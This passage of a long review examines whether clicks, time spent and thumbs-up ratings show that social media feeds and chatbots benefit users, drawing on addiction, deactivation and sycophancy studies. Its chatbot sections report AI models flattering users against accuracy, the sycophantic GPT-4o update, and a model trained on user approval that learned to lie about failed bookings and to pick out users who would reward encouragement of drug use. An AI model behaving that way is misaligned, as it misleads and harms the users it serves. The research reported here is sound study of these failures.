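Neither figure describes a typical user well. In *Digital addiction*, a policy brief on the same data, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) estimate that self-control problems account for less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. The average of 48 minutes would mislead a platform about both groups.

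The brief also estimates the loss in money by multiplying the unwanted time by half the temptation. The result is about 22 cents a day, or $4.62 over three weeks, which is close to the $4.20 that people paid to keep the limits. Across 254 million American users, that comes to $20.3 billion a year. But estimates of what users gain from a single platform run from $50 billion to over $300 billion a year, so people can overuse a product and still be better off with it.

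### Weak pulls, strong pulls and inattention

A temptation worth $1.09 an hour seems too weak to be a compulsion. Participants also gave up well over a third of their use for $2.50 an hour. By the definition given earlier, most of them responded to reasons. Some may still have been acting on a compulsive urge, since drug users with severe addictions sometimes cut down for rewards too. But the results suggest that much of the unwanted time was fairly easy to give up once people had a reason to pay attention.

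Participants also underestimated their future use. Those without a limit or payment used the apps 6.1 minutes a day (about 4%) more over the following weeks than they had predicted, even though the researchers had just told them their recent average. In the extension of the Kleinberg model discussed above, this kind of error lets a feed keep users who lose by each visit, but the error here was small. People were better at predicting habit formation, though they seem to have hardly acted on what they knew. They accurately forecast that the payment would leave them using the apps less, yet in the weeks before it started they cut down by only about 12% of what the study's model predicts for someone who fully takes habit into account.

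Reminders can help separate inattention from compulsion, because a reminder should be enough to stop someone who has merely lost track of time. In *Can't Stop*, Meinhardt, Dragic and colleagues (2026) followed 104 people for a week as they scrolled on TikTok, Instagram, Facebook and YouTube Shorts. When a session passed 15 minutes, the researchers' app randomly either showed a pop-up suggesting a break, made the video gradually harder to see, or made the phone vibrate more and more strongly. The pop-up stopped people fastest, but those who didn't stop at once soon came to rate it poorly. The researchers conclude that simple reminders work mainly for people who already want to stop.

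The type of interruption made little difference to people with low impulsivity, but it mattered a lot for impulsive people, who responded best to the plain pop-up. This is some evidence that a clear signal helps even people who find it hard to stop. But all three conditions interrupted the user, so the comparison can't show how many sessions would have ended anyway.

*'I Just Want to Hack Myself to Not Get Distracted'* (Lyngs, Lukoff and colleagues, 2020) reports an earlier experiment with 58 Oxford students who felt that Facebook often distracted them. For two weeks, one group had to type their reason for opening the site and then saw reminders of it, another used Facebook without its News Feed, and a control group saw only a change in background color. The reminders and the removal of the feed both helped students stay on task. The reminders led to fewer and shorter visits, while removing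 the feed led to shorter visits and less scrolling.

Many of the students found the reminders annoying, and some of those without a feed worried about missing information. A student can want less of the feed and still want to know when her seminar has moved. Tools that remove an unwanted part of a product usually also remove something people want, which may be one reason only 5% of the participants in *Digital Addiction* were using an app to limit their phone use when they joined.

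### A month without Facebook

If much of people's use does them no good, they should be better off when they stop. Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020), in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, paid people to deactivate Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 American midterm elections. Lyngs and colleagues report that 580 people deactivated and 1,081 were in the comparison group. Deactivating freed about an hour a day.

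People who deactivated spent more time offline, both watching television alone and seeing family and friends. They knew less about the news and held less polarized political views. Their subjective well-being, an index built from survey answers, rose by 0.09 standard deviations. If scores followed a bell curve, a random person who had deactivated would score higher than one who hadn't about 52.5% of the time. In *Digital Addiction*, paying people to use the apps less had the same average effect on well-being. That gain came mostly from better concentration and less distraction, while changes in happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety and depression were too small to distinguish from chance.

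Two later trials found even smaller effects. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Wittenbrink, 2025) compared people who deactivated either platform for the six weeks before the 2020 election with people who deactivated it for only the first week. An index of happiness, depression and anxiety improved by 0.060 standard deviations for Facebook and by 0.041 for Instagram. The 2026 brief makes a more favorable comparison, in which a gain of 0.09 is roughly 25 to 40% of what psychological interventions such as self-help therapy achieve, which isn't negligible for an intervention that only requires giving up a website.

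The gain in reported well-being shows that, on average, four weeks of Facebook did slightly less for people's well-being than what they did instead. It doesn't show that they had been using Facebook against their will. Someone can fully approve of his own pipe smoking and still feel better after a month without it. Nor would the lack of a gain show that people had been using Facebook willingly, since a person can be glad to get back an hour a day and still report the same level of happiness.

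People who had deactivated Facebook for a month went on using it much less once they were free to return, and they asked for less money to give it up than they had before. Allcott and colleagues conclude that the usual way of valuing such products, by how much people would need to be paid to give them up, may overstate what users gain. One possible explanation is habit formation, because people may want to use Facebook less after a month away from it. Another is that they had overestimated how much they would miss it and learned this only by leaving. In both cases, the amount they had asked for beforehand was a poor guide to how they would value Facebook after some time without it.

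An active user who asks for $100 to leave Facebook for a month is still expressing a real preference, and she probably expects to lose something. Whether that price shows that her use benefits her depends partly on whether she is comparing Facebook with her first few days without it or with life once she has got used to being without it.

### Users who would pay for everyone to leave

Quitting a platform could be bad for a person if everyone else is still on it. In the summer of 2023, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, asked American college students how they valued TikTok and Instagram under three conditions. Under each condition, the students made a series of choices between money and a four-week deactivation, with some chance that a choice would be carried out.

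First, the students decided how much they would need to be paid to deactivate their own accounts while everyone else kept theirs. They then made the same decision as if the researchers had also asked all participating students at their university to deactivate in return for money. Finally, they chose whether all these accounts, including their own, should be deactivated together, and they could either ask for payment or give up money to make it happen.

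| Average value to current users of four weeks' access | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving alone | $55 | $47 |
| Leaving after others have been asked to leave | $39 | $37 |
| Everyone leaving together | −$24 | −$6 |

The negative numbers mean that the average user would pay for everyone to leave. Sixty percent of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users were willing to pay for this. When the researchers ran the same procedure on map apps with other students, the average was clearly positive, meaning that the average user would have to be paid to accept everyone leaving. A general tendency to vote for switching apps off therefore can't explain the result.

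If a world without TikTok is worth $0 to the average user, having TikTok when everyone else has it too is worth −$24. She would need to be paid $55 to quit while everyone else stays, so being the only one without it is worth −$79. She therefore stays, although she would prefer that TikTok didn't exist. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap and compare it to a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each person does what is best given the others' choices and all end up worse off.

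People can be trapped in this way without any lapse of self-control. A trapped student can open TikTok at nine, stop at half past as she planned, and still agree with that decision the next morning. If Phone Dashboard offered her a limit that applied only to her, she would have no reason to accept it, because it would move her closer to the −$79. Joel would gladly accept one. Researchers can tell the two kinds of user apart by asking whether they want to be restricted alone or only along with everybody else. The $55 is evidence against compulsion in the average user, since someone who wants to be rid of an app shouldn't need to be paid to give it up.

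Students asking for money to give up a platform isn't conclusive evidence that they want to use it, because smokers who want to quit might also ask for money to go without cigarettes for a month. The survey design in *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) also had no way to record that a student would pay to be kept off TikTok alone. Anyone can deactivate an account for free, so the scale stopped at zero, which 8% of TikTok users and 14% of Instagram users picked. Students who preferred a world without the platform most often said they still used it for fear of missing out. Some mentioned addiction, so a few may use it both because they fear missing out and because they can't resist it.

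The dollar amounts are less reliable than the pattern. Only 57% of the TikTok users and 46% of the Instagram users who began the surveys agreed to join a deactivation study, and those who refused probably value the platforms more. Among Instagram users, 39% of those who refused said they would prefer a world without it, compared with 57% of those who agreed. Most participants were women. The researchers had promised to run a mass deactivation only if they recruited two-thirds of the students at a university. That never happened, although participants on average put the chance at 45%. When the researchers asked TikTok users directly whether they would rather live in a world without it, 33% said yes, compared with the 60% who had been willing to pay.

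Even so, the trap reveals a problem with treating engagement as a measure of benefit that the other studies don't address. The student wants to open the app, endorses that desire, gets what she wanted, and is better off after each visit than if she had stayed away. But adding up these benefits would give the wrong answer about whether TikTok's existence is good for her, because part of each benefit is avoiding a loss that the app's popularity creates. Companies can make money by increasing that loss. Bursztyn and colleagues point out that a firm can raise demand by making life worse for people who don't use its product, without improving the product.

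### Chatbots and dependence

The evidence for chatbots is newer and weaker. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-week trial that OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran with 981 people. The researchers randomly assigned people to use ChatGPT by text or with one of two voices, and to talk about personal matters, impersonal ones or whatever they liked. People who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended the trial lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and more prone to problematic use, and they socialized less with other people.

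The trial randomly assigned the voice and the topic, but participants chose how long to use the chatbot beyond a required few minutes a day. Heavy use may have made people lonelier, or lonely people may have talked to ChatGPT more, and either would explain the association between time and loneliness. The trial also had no comparison group that went the month without a chatbot. The randomized results were less alarming, as the voices at first seemed to reduce loneliness and dependence compared with text, but this advantage faded among heavy users.

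In a paper for the 2026 CHI conference on human-computer interaction, Shen and colleagues analyzed 334 Reddit posts about addictive chatbot use. They sorted the accounts into types, such as people absorbed in role-play stories, people attached to a chatbot companion and people who could not stop asking a chatbot questions. Such posts can show that some users' urges fit the definition of compulsive. For example, a person who deletes a companion app, reinstalls it the same night and asks strangers for help has a settled wish to stop using it but has failed to keep to that wish.

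The posts can't show how many users feel hooked, because the researchers collected them for describing that feeling, from forums where people discuss it. Users who are content to chat for three hours, or who tried a chatbot twice and forgot about it, have little reason to post about their self-control.

A critical review published in *Addictive Behaviors Reports* in 2026 concludes that there is not enough evidence to call chatbot use a behavioral addiction. Many heavy users could still be unhappy. To support a diagnosis, researchers would have to follow people over time and show that they keep using a chatbot despite serious harm and with little control over their use. The smaller claim that people use chatbots more than they want to would be easier to test. Researchers could offer users self-set daily limits, as in *Digital Addiction*, and record whether they accept them, keep them and pay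 for them.

### What the word "addiction" adds

Part of the dispute comes from two definitions of addiction. Economists call a product addictive if it combines habit formation with self-control problems. Both come in degrees, so a person who overuses YouTube by five minutes a day and would miss it a little next week is slightly addicted. Psychiatrists use the word for disorders. According to the 2026 brief by Allcott and colleagues, the American diagnostic manual DSM-5 recognizes gambling disorder as a behavioral addiction, characterized by difficulty controlling the behavior and persistence despite harm, but doesn't list social media addiction.

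Estimates of how many people are affected depend on how strictly researchers define the problem. Lyngs and colleagues cite studies that found problematic Facebook use in anywhere from 3.1% of a representative American sample to 47% of students at a Malaysian university. The lower figure comes from researchers at Facebook, who counted only people who reported both a lack of control and harm to their sleep, relationships or work. In *Digital Addiction*, 41% of participants often or always had at least one of nine experiences that the researchers associate with severe addiction, such as trying and failing to use their phone less, but on average only 11% had any particular one.

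People also call themselves addicted too readily. Anderson and Wood (2025), in *Overestimates of social media addiction are common but costly*, surveyed 380 American Instagram users. Some 18% agreed at least somewhat that they were addicted, but only 2% had symptoms that put them at risk of addiction. The others who felt addicted probably had strong habits. In another experiment, users prompted to think of their use as an addiction reported less control over it. So people who say in a survey that they are addicted may be repeating a word they have read in the news, and using that word may make a habit seem harder to change than it is.

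Regulators have begun to judge product designs without waiting for agreement on whether heavy use is an addiction. In February 2026 the European Commission announced its preliminary finding that TikTok's addictive design, including infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and its personalized recommender system, breaches the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. In the Commission's preliminary view, TikTok had not adequately assessed how these features could harm users' physical and mental well-being, and its screen-time tools were too easy to dismiss. A company can reply to a preliminary finding before the Commission decides. Because the law requires platforms to assess and reduce risks, the Commission did not have to establish how many users are addicted or how much of their viewing they regret.

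A rule that targets addictive features needs a way to distinguish them from features that people simply like, since both lengthen sessions. The 2026 brief suggests asking what users would choose in advance. A feature is only entertaining if they would want to allow themselves more of it in future, and addictive in the relevant sense if they would want to restrict it. Autoplay could be entertaining for someone who plays music while cooking and addictive for Joel.

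### How much of the use is unwanted

*Digital Addiction* supports three estimates of the share of use that people would rather do without. The middle estimate combines two survey results. About 42% of participants said they used their phones the right amount, and almost everyone else said they used them too much. Those who said too much wanted to cut their use by an average of 34%, which averages out to roughly 20% across all participants.

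| Source of the estimate | Share of use |
|---|---|
| Reduction measured when people could set their own limits | 16% of use of the six kinds of app |
| Reduction people said they would ideally make | about 20% of all phone use |
| Long-run reduction predicted by the model without self-control problems | 31% of use of the six kinds of app |

A reasonable estimate is therefore that the adults in this study, planning ahead, would have cut a sixth to a third of their time on these products. The lower part of that range is better supported because it requires no assumption about habits. Engagement totals mostly record use that people accept, but a substantial part is unwanted, and much of that part comes from a minority of users.

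These figures describe American adults in 2020, early in the pandemic and before short videos spread across the major platforms. According to the 2026 brief, such videos may have changed the kind and amount of overuse, and the study provides no evidence about users under 18. The share could now be higher, and probably is for feeds of short videos. The chatbot studies described here give no comparable estimate, so the figure should not be applied to chatbots.

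The unwanted share also sets an upper limit on compulsive use, at least among people who know they want to cut down. It includes people who lost track of time and would have stopped if reminded, and people who would have stopped for a dollar or two. Under the stricter definition, use is compulsive only if it continues despite real attempts to stop, which is most likely among the 13% of participants with more than 100 unwanted minutes a day. The unwanted share doesn't include the trapped students. Because they would plan to use TikTok and then use it as planned, an experiment with self-set limits would count all their minutes as wanted.

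## What a high rating shows

An app can start the next video before a viewer has formed an opinion of the last one, but to rate a video, the viewer has to stop and judge whether it was any good. Ratings might therefore avoid much of the trouble with clicks and minutes watched, since it's hard to see why an urge to keep watching would also make someone press a thumbs-up button afterwards. Chatbot companies depend on this being true more than companies that run feeds do, because they use people's judgments of answers to train the chatbot itself.

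A rater who takes a moment to judge an item can still get it wrong. She may give too much weight to its appeal, or she may be mistaken about what it did for her. Economists and computer scientists have modeled the first error, and the evidence on the second comes mainly from studies of chatbots.

### Enrichment and temptation

Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, describe each item on a platform by two numbers that differ from user to user. Enrichment, u, is the value the user gets from the item. Temptation, v, is its immediate appeal, whatever its value. They deliberately leave open what enrichment consists of, so it could be long-term benefit, what users say they prefer, or anything else that users really wish to maximize. A user picks whichever option, on the platform or off it, has the highest choice score:

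Choice score = λ_C × u + (1 − λ_C) × v

After watching or reading the item, she gives it a rating that depends on a feedback score:

Feedback score = λ_F × u + (1 − λ_F) × v

The two weights, λ_C for choosing and λ_F for rating, lie between 0 and 1. A higher feedback score never produces a lower rating. Anwar and colleagues assume that λ_F is larger than λ_C for every user, because people usually reflect more when they rate something than when they choose it. Temptation can still affect the rating if λ_F is below 1.

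This model concerns which item a user picks, while the one by Kleinberg and colleagues concerns how long she stays. It also doesn't divide her into two selves. Anwar and colleagues think the model suits film and video sites better than social networks, where people take in a post almost as soon as they see it.

Suppose a user has three things to watch. The table's enrichment and temptation figures are invented. Its weights, 0.25 for choice and 0.75 for feedback, are the typical values that Anwar and colleagues gave their simulated users.

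| Item | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score | Feedback score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documentary about a river | 8 | 2 | 3.5 | 6.5 |
| Celebrity travel show | 6 | 9 | 8.25 | 6.75 |
| Clip of a shouting match | 2 | 9 | 7.25 | 3.75 |

She clicks the travel show and would also rate it higher than the documentary, although the documentary would enrich her more. The travel show scores 7 points higher on temptation and 2 points lower on enrichment, so she would rate the documentary higher only if enrichment weighed more than 3.5 times as much as temptation. That requires a λ_F above 7/9, or about 0.78.

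Ratings still do better than clicks in this example because they rank the shouting match far below the documentary, while clicks rank it well above. A company that switched from clicks to ratings would stop recommending the shouting match but would still favor the travel show over the documentary. In general, ratings go wrong when two items are close in enrichment but far apart in temptation. Such pairs may become a larger part of the problem once a company has removed its worst content.

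Nobody has measured the weights. Anwar and colleagues base their assumption about them on psychological theories of reflection. They also cite evidence that people plan to watch different films from the ones they end up watching, but that evidence doesn't cover ratings. They tested their recommender on simulated users and on MovieLens, a collection of 32 million film ratings from about 201,000 people. MovieLens doesn't record which films people were shown but didn't choose, so the researchers simulated the clicks. They also set λ_F to 1, reasoning that the site exists mainly to collect ratings and that temptation probably doesn't affect those ratings. This setting assumes that a rating equals enrichment, so the test couldn't show whether that is true of real ratings.

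The weight a rating deserves probably also depends on the question asked. In the experiment by Khambatta and colleagues, people enjoyed one set of articles more but felt better off after reading the other, so "Did you enjoy it?" and "Did it do you good?" would have produced opposite rankings. A thumbs-up button doesn't specify a question, so two people who press it may be answering different ones.

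Even perfect ratings would not tell a platform what to recommend. One of the three researchers once ordered *Lawrence of Arabia*, which lasts nearly four hours, from Netflix's old DVD service and returned it four months later, unwatched. The same researcher finally saw it on a 15-hour flight, with little else to do. A recommender that wants to enrich people therefore has to consider whether they will choose an item and what they will do if they don't. For a single item, the quantity to maximize is

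P(user chooses it) × u(item) + P(user declines) × average u(alternative)

Suppose, again with invented figures, that the user would accept the documentary 20% of the time and the travel show 70% of the time. If she would otherwise be gambling online, which is worth 1 to her, recommending the documentary gives her 2.4 on average and recommending the travel show gives her 4.5. If she would otherwise be studying for an exam, which is worth 7, the documentary gives her 7.2 and the travel show 6.3, because the travel show often keeps her from studying. In the simulations, users did worse with a recommender that followed ratings than with one that followed clicks when the alternatives off the platform were more tempting and less enriching than the items on it.

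The user in this model always knows how enriching an item was but gives that knowledge too little weight. This simplification is reasonable for films but much less so for advice, because someone who asks for advice usually can't tell at the time whether it is good.

### How people rate a chatbot that agrees with them

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, gave 11 language models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. Reddit users had judged the writer to be in the wrong in every post, but the models cleared the writer in 51% of them on average.

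The researchers then ran two experiments. In one, 804 people imagined being in such a quarrel and read an AI answer that either took their side or agreed with the Reddit verdict. In the other, 800 people spent eight rounds discussing a real conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat their actions as either justified or unjustified. The table shows how the average answers of people who got the agreeable AI differed from those of the other group.

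| Outcome | Imagined quarrel | Own quarrel |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the AI's response | 9% higher | 9% higher |
| Likelihood of using it for similar questions | 13% higher | 13% higher |
| Belief that one had acted rightly | 62% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to make amends | 28% lower | 10% lower |

The chatbot version that got better ratings also left people more sure of themselves and less inclined to apologize. This looks like worse judgment in the imagined quarrels, where outsiders had found the person at fault. It is harder to tell in people's own quarrels, because nobody independent had heard both sides and some participants may have had nothing to apologize for. All the outcomes were self-reported right after the conversation, and nobody checked whether people later apologized or used the chatbot again.

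Participants called the AI objective, fair or honest about as often when it was built to agree with them as when it wasn't. Many people who rated the agreeable version highly therefore probably approved of it as an impartial assessment. They also had less to judge it by, because the agreeable version was less likely to mention the other person in the quarrel or consider that person's point of view.

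The weakness of this comparison is that the other version was told to find fault with the user, so the 9% gap could reflect dislike of criticism as much as a liking for praise. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) therefore compared an agreeable AI with a neutral one that presented several perspectives without taking sides. In one experiment with 1,099 people, a single conversation with the agreeable AI did not make them blame the other party more, or consider that party's view less, than a conversation with the neutral one did. Cheng and colleagues measured different outcomes, but the result suggests that part of the effect they found came from a critical AI making people more contrite.

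Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, also found that disagreement affects ratings more than extra flattery does. They tested four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One had no special instructions, one was instructed to put accuracy before agreement, and two were instructed to be agreeable to different degrees. Each of 200 people discussed three policy questions, such as whether governments should ban single-use plastics, with one version. On five-point scales, the accuracy-first version averaged 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for the ordinary version. The agreeable versions did not score significantly higher than the ordinary one.

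The ordinary version was already quite agreeable. On three sets of questions, it sided with the user between 72% and 80% of the time, while a neutral model would do so about half the time. In a separate test, a simulated user kept pressing the model to accept a wrong answer. The accuracy-first version ended with the right answer 82% of the time, the ordinary version 60%, and the most agreeable version 9%. Without pressure, all four versions did about equally well on a test of general knowledge.

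These results do not show that anyone prefers wrong answers, because the people who rated the chatbots were discussing matters of opinion and never saw a chatbot give in on a fact. Naveed and Fain point out that their instructions changed the chatbot's tone as well as its willingness to disagree, so people may have disliked the accuracy-first version's tone. In a second experiment, 198 people used one of the four versions for feedback on emails they had written, and the final emails were about equally good in all four groups. On an ordinary task like that, a sycophantic assistant may do no harm that should have lowered its ratings.

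### Choosing the agreeable one

Ibrahim and colleagues also had 500 participants choose between an agreeable, a neutral and a challenging AI. Each participant described a personal situation and had a short conversation about it with each AI. The AIs were unlabeled and came in random order. When asked which one they would most like to continue with, 54.6% picked the agreeable one, compared with the third expected by chance.

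When participants explained their choices, those who chose the agreeable AI were especially likely to say that it understood them best and was easy to talk to. They were no more likely than the others to say that their choice gave the most useful advice. Those who chose the challenging AI were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice.

In a longer experiment, the same researchers randomly assigned 1,364 people to one of the three versions or to no AI. People in the AI groups had 12 conversations over three weeks about topics such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. Compared with people using the neutral AI, those using the agreeable one found it more helpful and felt better and more understood after each conversation. The feeling of being understood grew over the three weeks.

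Over the same period, they reported less satisfaction with their dealings with other people (5.51 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group). They spent no less time with others, and their general emotional well-being did not differ. The loss is small, and Ibrahim and colleagues had picked topics on which unquestioning agreement was likely to do harm. But ratings of each chat stayed high throughout, and a rating given at the end of a conversation can hardly reflect a loss like this. A user who feels a little less satisfied with her friends this month has no reason to connect that with a pleasant chat three weeks ago.

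### What happened to ratings after regret

The experiments used chatbots that researchers had instructed to agree, but Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked at how people rated ordinary conversations with Claude, the chatbot made by Anthropic, where some of the researchers work. They focused on conversations with what they call disempowerment potential, which could lead a user to believe something false about the world, adopt a moral judgment that is not really their own, or act against their values. An AI system classified the conversations, and over 95% of its severity ratings were within one level of a human's.

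Severe cases were rare. Among 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, the most common severe type, a potential to distort the user's view of reality, occurred in 0.076%, or about one in 1,300. Moderate cases were more common, especially in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, where about 8% had at least moderate potential of some kind. The chatbot distorted users' views of reality most often by endorsing what they already believed, and much less often by inventing false information.

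To see how users felt about such conversations, the researchers used a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distorted beliefs had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than rated conversations overall, as did those with similar potential for borrowed moral judgments or for delegated actions. The pattern was consistent across subject areas, so it did not arise just because people rate conversations about some subjects, such as relationships, more generously.

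The researchers then looked at conversations in which the potential seemed to have been realized. When the user had adopted a false belief, the share of thumbs-up ratings was again above the baseline. When the user had acted on the chatbot's advice or accepted its moral judgment and the conversation contained signs that this had gone wrong, the share was well below the baseline. Those signs often included regret. In the larger sample, about 50 users had sent messages drafted or coached by Claude to partners, relatives or people they were dating, and many wrote afterwards that they regretted it, in phrases such as "it wasn't me".

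Part of this contrast follows from the method, because the researchers mostly recognized a bad outcome by the user's complaint, and people who complain are likely to press thumbs-down. But the contrast also shows that ratings depended on what users had found out by the time they rated. People who had come to believe in a conspiracy against them had not discovered a problem, and many of them thanked the chatbot. Someone who sends a bad message and loses a friend days later may never reopen the conversation to change a thumbs-up. The rated sample therefore probably contains many approvals that users would withdraw if asked a month later.

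Sharma and colleagues list reasons for caution. Each rating applies to a whole conversation, and we can't know how the same user would have rated a different answer. People who rate conversations may be unusual. A conversation with the potential for harm may not cause any harm. For example, someone who lets Claude write a difficult letter to a landlord may have given away a decision, but she may be entirely glad of it.

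### What training does with approval

Mistaken ratings matter more once a company trains on them. Suppose that people comparing a flattering answer with a frank one pick the flattering answer 55% of the time (an invented figure). Under the reward-model formula given earlier, the flattering answer then scores about 0.2 points higher, the natural logarithm of 55/45. Training that only raised the score would make the chatbot flatter everyone, including the 45% who preferred frankness. A small average preference can become a general habit unless something else in the training counteracts it.

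A chatbot that can tell users apart might learn to flatter only those who reward it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model on approval from simulated users, whose feedback came from other language models. The model learned to tell users that failed bookings had gone through and to encourage drug use in those who wanted such encouragement. When only 2% of the simulated users rewarded this encouragement, the model learned to recognize them and behaved normally with almost everyone else. The researchers decided in advance what the simulated users would reward, so the experiment shows what training can produce if such users exist, but not how common they are.

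A company's actual reward model may be less easily swayed. Sharma and colleagues took one trained to prefer helpful, honest and harmless answers and used it to pick the best of up to 32 answers to each of 360 artificial prompts, which they had written to invite answers with disempowerment potential. Picking by the reward model's score did not much change the share of such answers. So this model did little to push the chatbot toward or away from taking over people's judgments.

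The best-known case from a real product is the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI released in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw on 28 April. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. One of several changes in the update was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that the changes together weakened its main training signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that user feedback probably amplified the problem because it can favor agreeable answers.

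Ratings also misled OpenAI when it decided whether to release the update. The new version did well in automated tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said that the model's behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI went with the users' reactions and later called this the wrong decision. Thumbs ratings were part of both the training and the trial, so a bias in them that made the model worse would also have made it look better in the trial.

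OpenAI hasn't published figures showing how much the thumbs data contributed, and it changed other things at the same time, including how the model used its memory of earlier conversations. User feedback was also among the signals OpenAI was watching in the two days before it concluded that something was wrong. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. It still considers a thumbs-down useful because it usually means that something went wrong. That is plausible for a broken link or a garbled answer. But a user might give a thumbs-down to an accurate forecast for his business, and a chatbot trained on that rating would learn to be more encouraging.

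### Compelled and misinformed approval

Suppose Nadia has quarreled with her sister over who should look after their mother. She describes the quarrel to a chatbot and asks whether she was unfair. It tells her that her sister was unreasonable, and Nadia gives the answer a thumbs-up. Unlike Joel, she has no settled wish to stop asking chatbots for advice, hasn't tried and failed to stop, and would defend her rating the next morning. Her approval is sincere and nothing compelled it, but she gave it without knowing something important.

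Nadia might not know, for instance, that her sister could have got the same verdict. Naveed and Fain gave their chatbots 1,591 pairs of stories, each describing one conflict from opposite sides. The ordinary version told both sides that they were not at fault in 25% of the pairs, the most agreeable version in 63%, and even the accuracy-first version in 19%. If Nadia learned that her chatbot would have sided with whoever was typing, she would have good reason to take back her thumbs-up. Telling Joel more about his videos would change nothing, because he already knows enough to stop.

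The inference from behavior to benefit therefore fails at different steps for Joel and Nadia. For Joel it fails at the first step, because his clicks don't show that he wants, on reflection, to be watching. Nadia did want the answer she approved of, and where the inference fails depends on why she wanted it. If she hoped to find out whether she had been unfair, the mistake is to assume that the chatbot gave her what she wanted. If she was sure she was right and only wanted to hear it, she got what she wanted, but the want rested on a false belief, and on many theories of well-being, satisfying it would not benefit her.

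Her approval could also be short-sighted even if she isn't mistaken about the answer. She might know that the chatbot is on her side and enjoy that for an evening, without considering that she will now put off calling her sister for another month. Her rating would then accurately reflect her enjoyment that evening but not the delay.

The two failures call for different remedies. A usage limit might help Joel, but it wouldn't help Nadia, who could get a one-sided answer in her first minute. She needs better information, or a chance to rate the advice again after she has seen her sister. Cheng and colleagues suggest that people may like sycophantic answers less once they recognize the sycophancy, as they would stop trusting a friend whose praise turned out to be insincere. These experiments didn't test that. The participants who chose between three chatbots didn't know that one was built to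 agree with them.

People can sincerely approve of something they use compulsively. Someone who feels driven to ask a chatbot for reassurance twenty times a day may approve of every answer, and a company that looked only at his ratings would see a satisfied customer.

### Users who know what they are getting

Some users evidently understand sycophancy and still approve of it, so their approval can't be called misinformed. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) analyzes users' discussions of ChatGPT's sycophancy. About 10% of the discussions expressed positive feelings about it or about related behavior, and some users valued it as comfort in a difficult time or as a place to think aloud without being judged. About 9.5% voiced serious concern, particularly that it would validate harmful thoughts, and roughly another 1% said that they no longer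 knew when to believe the chatbot. These figures can't be applied to everyone, because people who join such discussions have thought about sycophancy more than most users.

The 54.6% who chose the agreeable AI may include many such people. They said they chose it because it understood them and was easy to talk to, which was probably an accurate description of how the conversation felt. Someone who wants sympathy after being fired, and gets it, has satisfied a real desire. On a preference-satisfaction theory, her high rating is good evidence that the conversation did her some good. A hedonist would agree, because people felt better after talking to the agreeable AI, though the lack of any difference in general emotional well-being after three weeks suggests the effect did not last.

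Her rating is not evidence about anything else she wanted. Besides sympathy, she may need to know whether she can appeal against her dismissal and by what date. If the chatbot comforts her and tells her there is no hurry, she may press thumbs-up and miss the deadline. She welcomed the comfort, but she didn't know that the advice about timing was wrong. A chatbot can be both agreeable and accurate, and a user who wants it to be agreeable may still want accurate answers.

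Other users want the chatbot to decide for them. Sharma and colleagues describe people who called Claude "Master", asked its permission for everyday decisions and said it knew better than they did. The researchers acknowledge that the high ratings for conversations with disempowerment potential could reflect a robust human desire to defer. They also argue that deference isn't harmful in itself, since children rightly defer to their parents and some adults willingly give up authority in relationships.

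Deference is a harder case than comfort. A user can tell right away whether she is getting sympathy, but she can't judge a decision she has handed over until later. Even someone who is generally happy to defer may come to reject the result. Some users who regretted sending messages Claude had drafted wrote that they should have listened to their own intuition, although they had willingly asked for the wording. Parfit's distinction is useful here because a user's preference about living this way as a whole, with its results in view, is better evidence of how well the arrangement suits him than his approval of each instruction as it arrives.

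Researchers could tell raters how the chatbot had been set up, then ask them to rate the same conversation again to see how many stood by their approval. Cheng and colleagues came close to this in the experiment on people's own quarrels. They told every participant at the end whether the AI had been assigned to agree or disagree, but they had already collected the ratings.

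## Return visits, surveys and user controls as better evidence

Nadia would be better able to judge her chatbot's advice after seeing her sister again, and Joel would judge his evening better the next morning than at eleven at night. Clicks and thumbs-up ratings come too early to capture these later judgments. Researchers have therefore looked for signals that come later or take more effort, such as whether people return to a product, how they answer surveys, and whether they use the controls and limits it offers.

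### Return visits

*System-2 Recommenders* (Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues, 2024) proposes using people's return visits to a feed to infer how useful each session was to them. The idea is that a tempting session draws people back soon afterwards but its pull fades quickly, while a useful session keeps bringing them back for longer.

They model visits as a Hawkes process, in which each event makes further events more likely for a while, as an earthquake does with aftershocks. At any moment, a user's rate of visits is

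Visit rate = μ + Σ [α₁β₁e^(−β₁s) + α₂β₂e^(−β₂s)]

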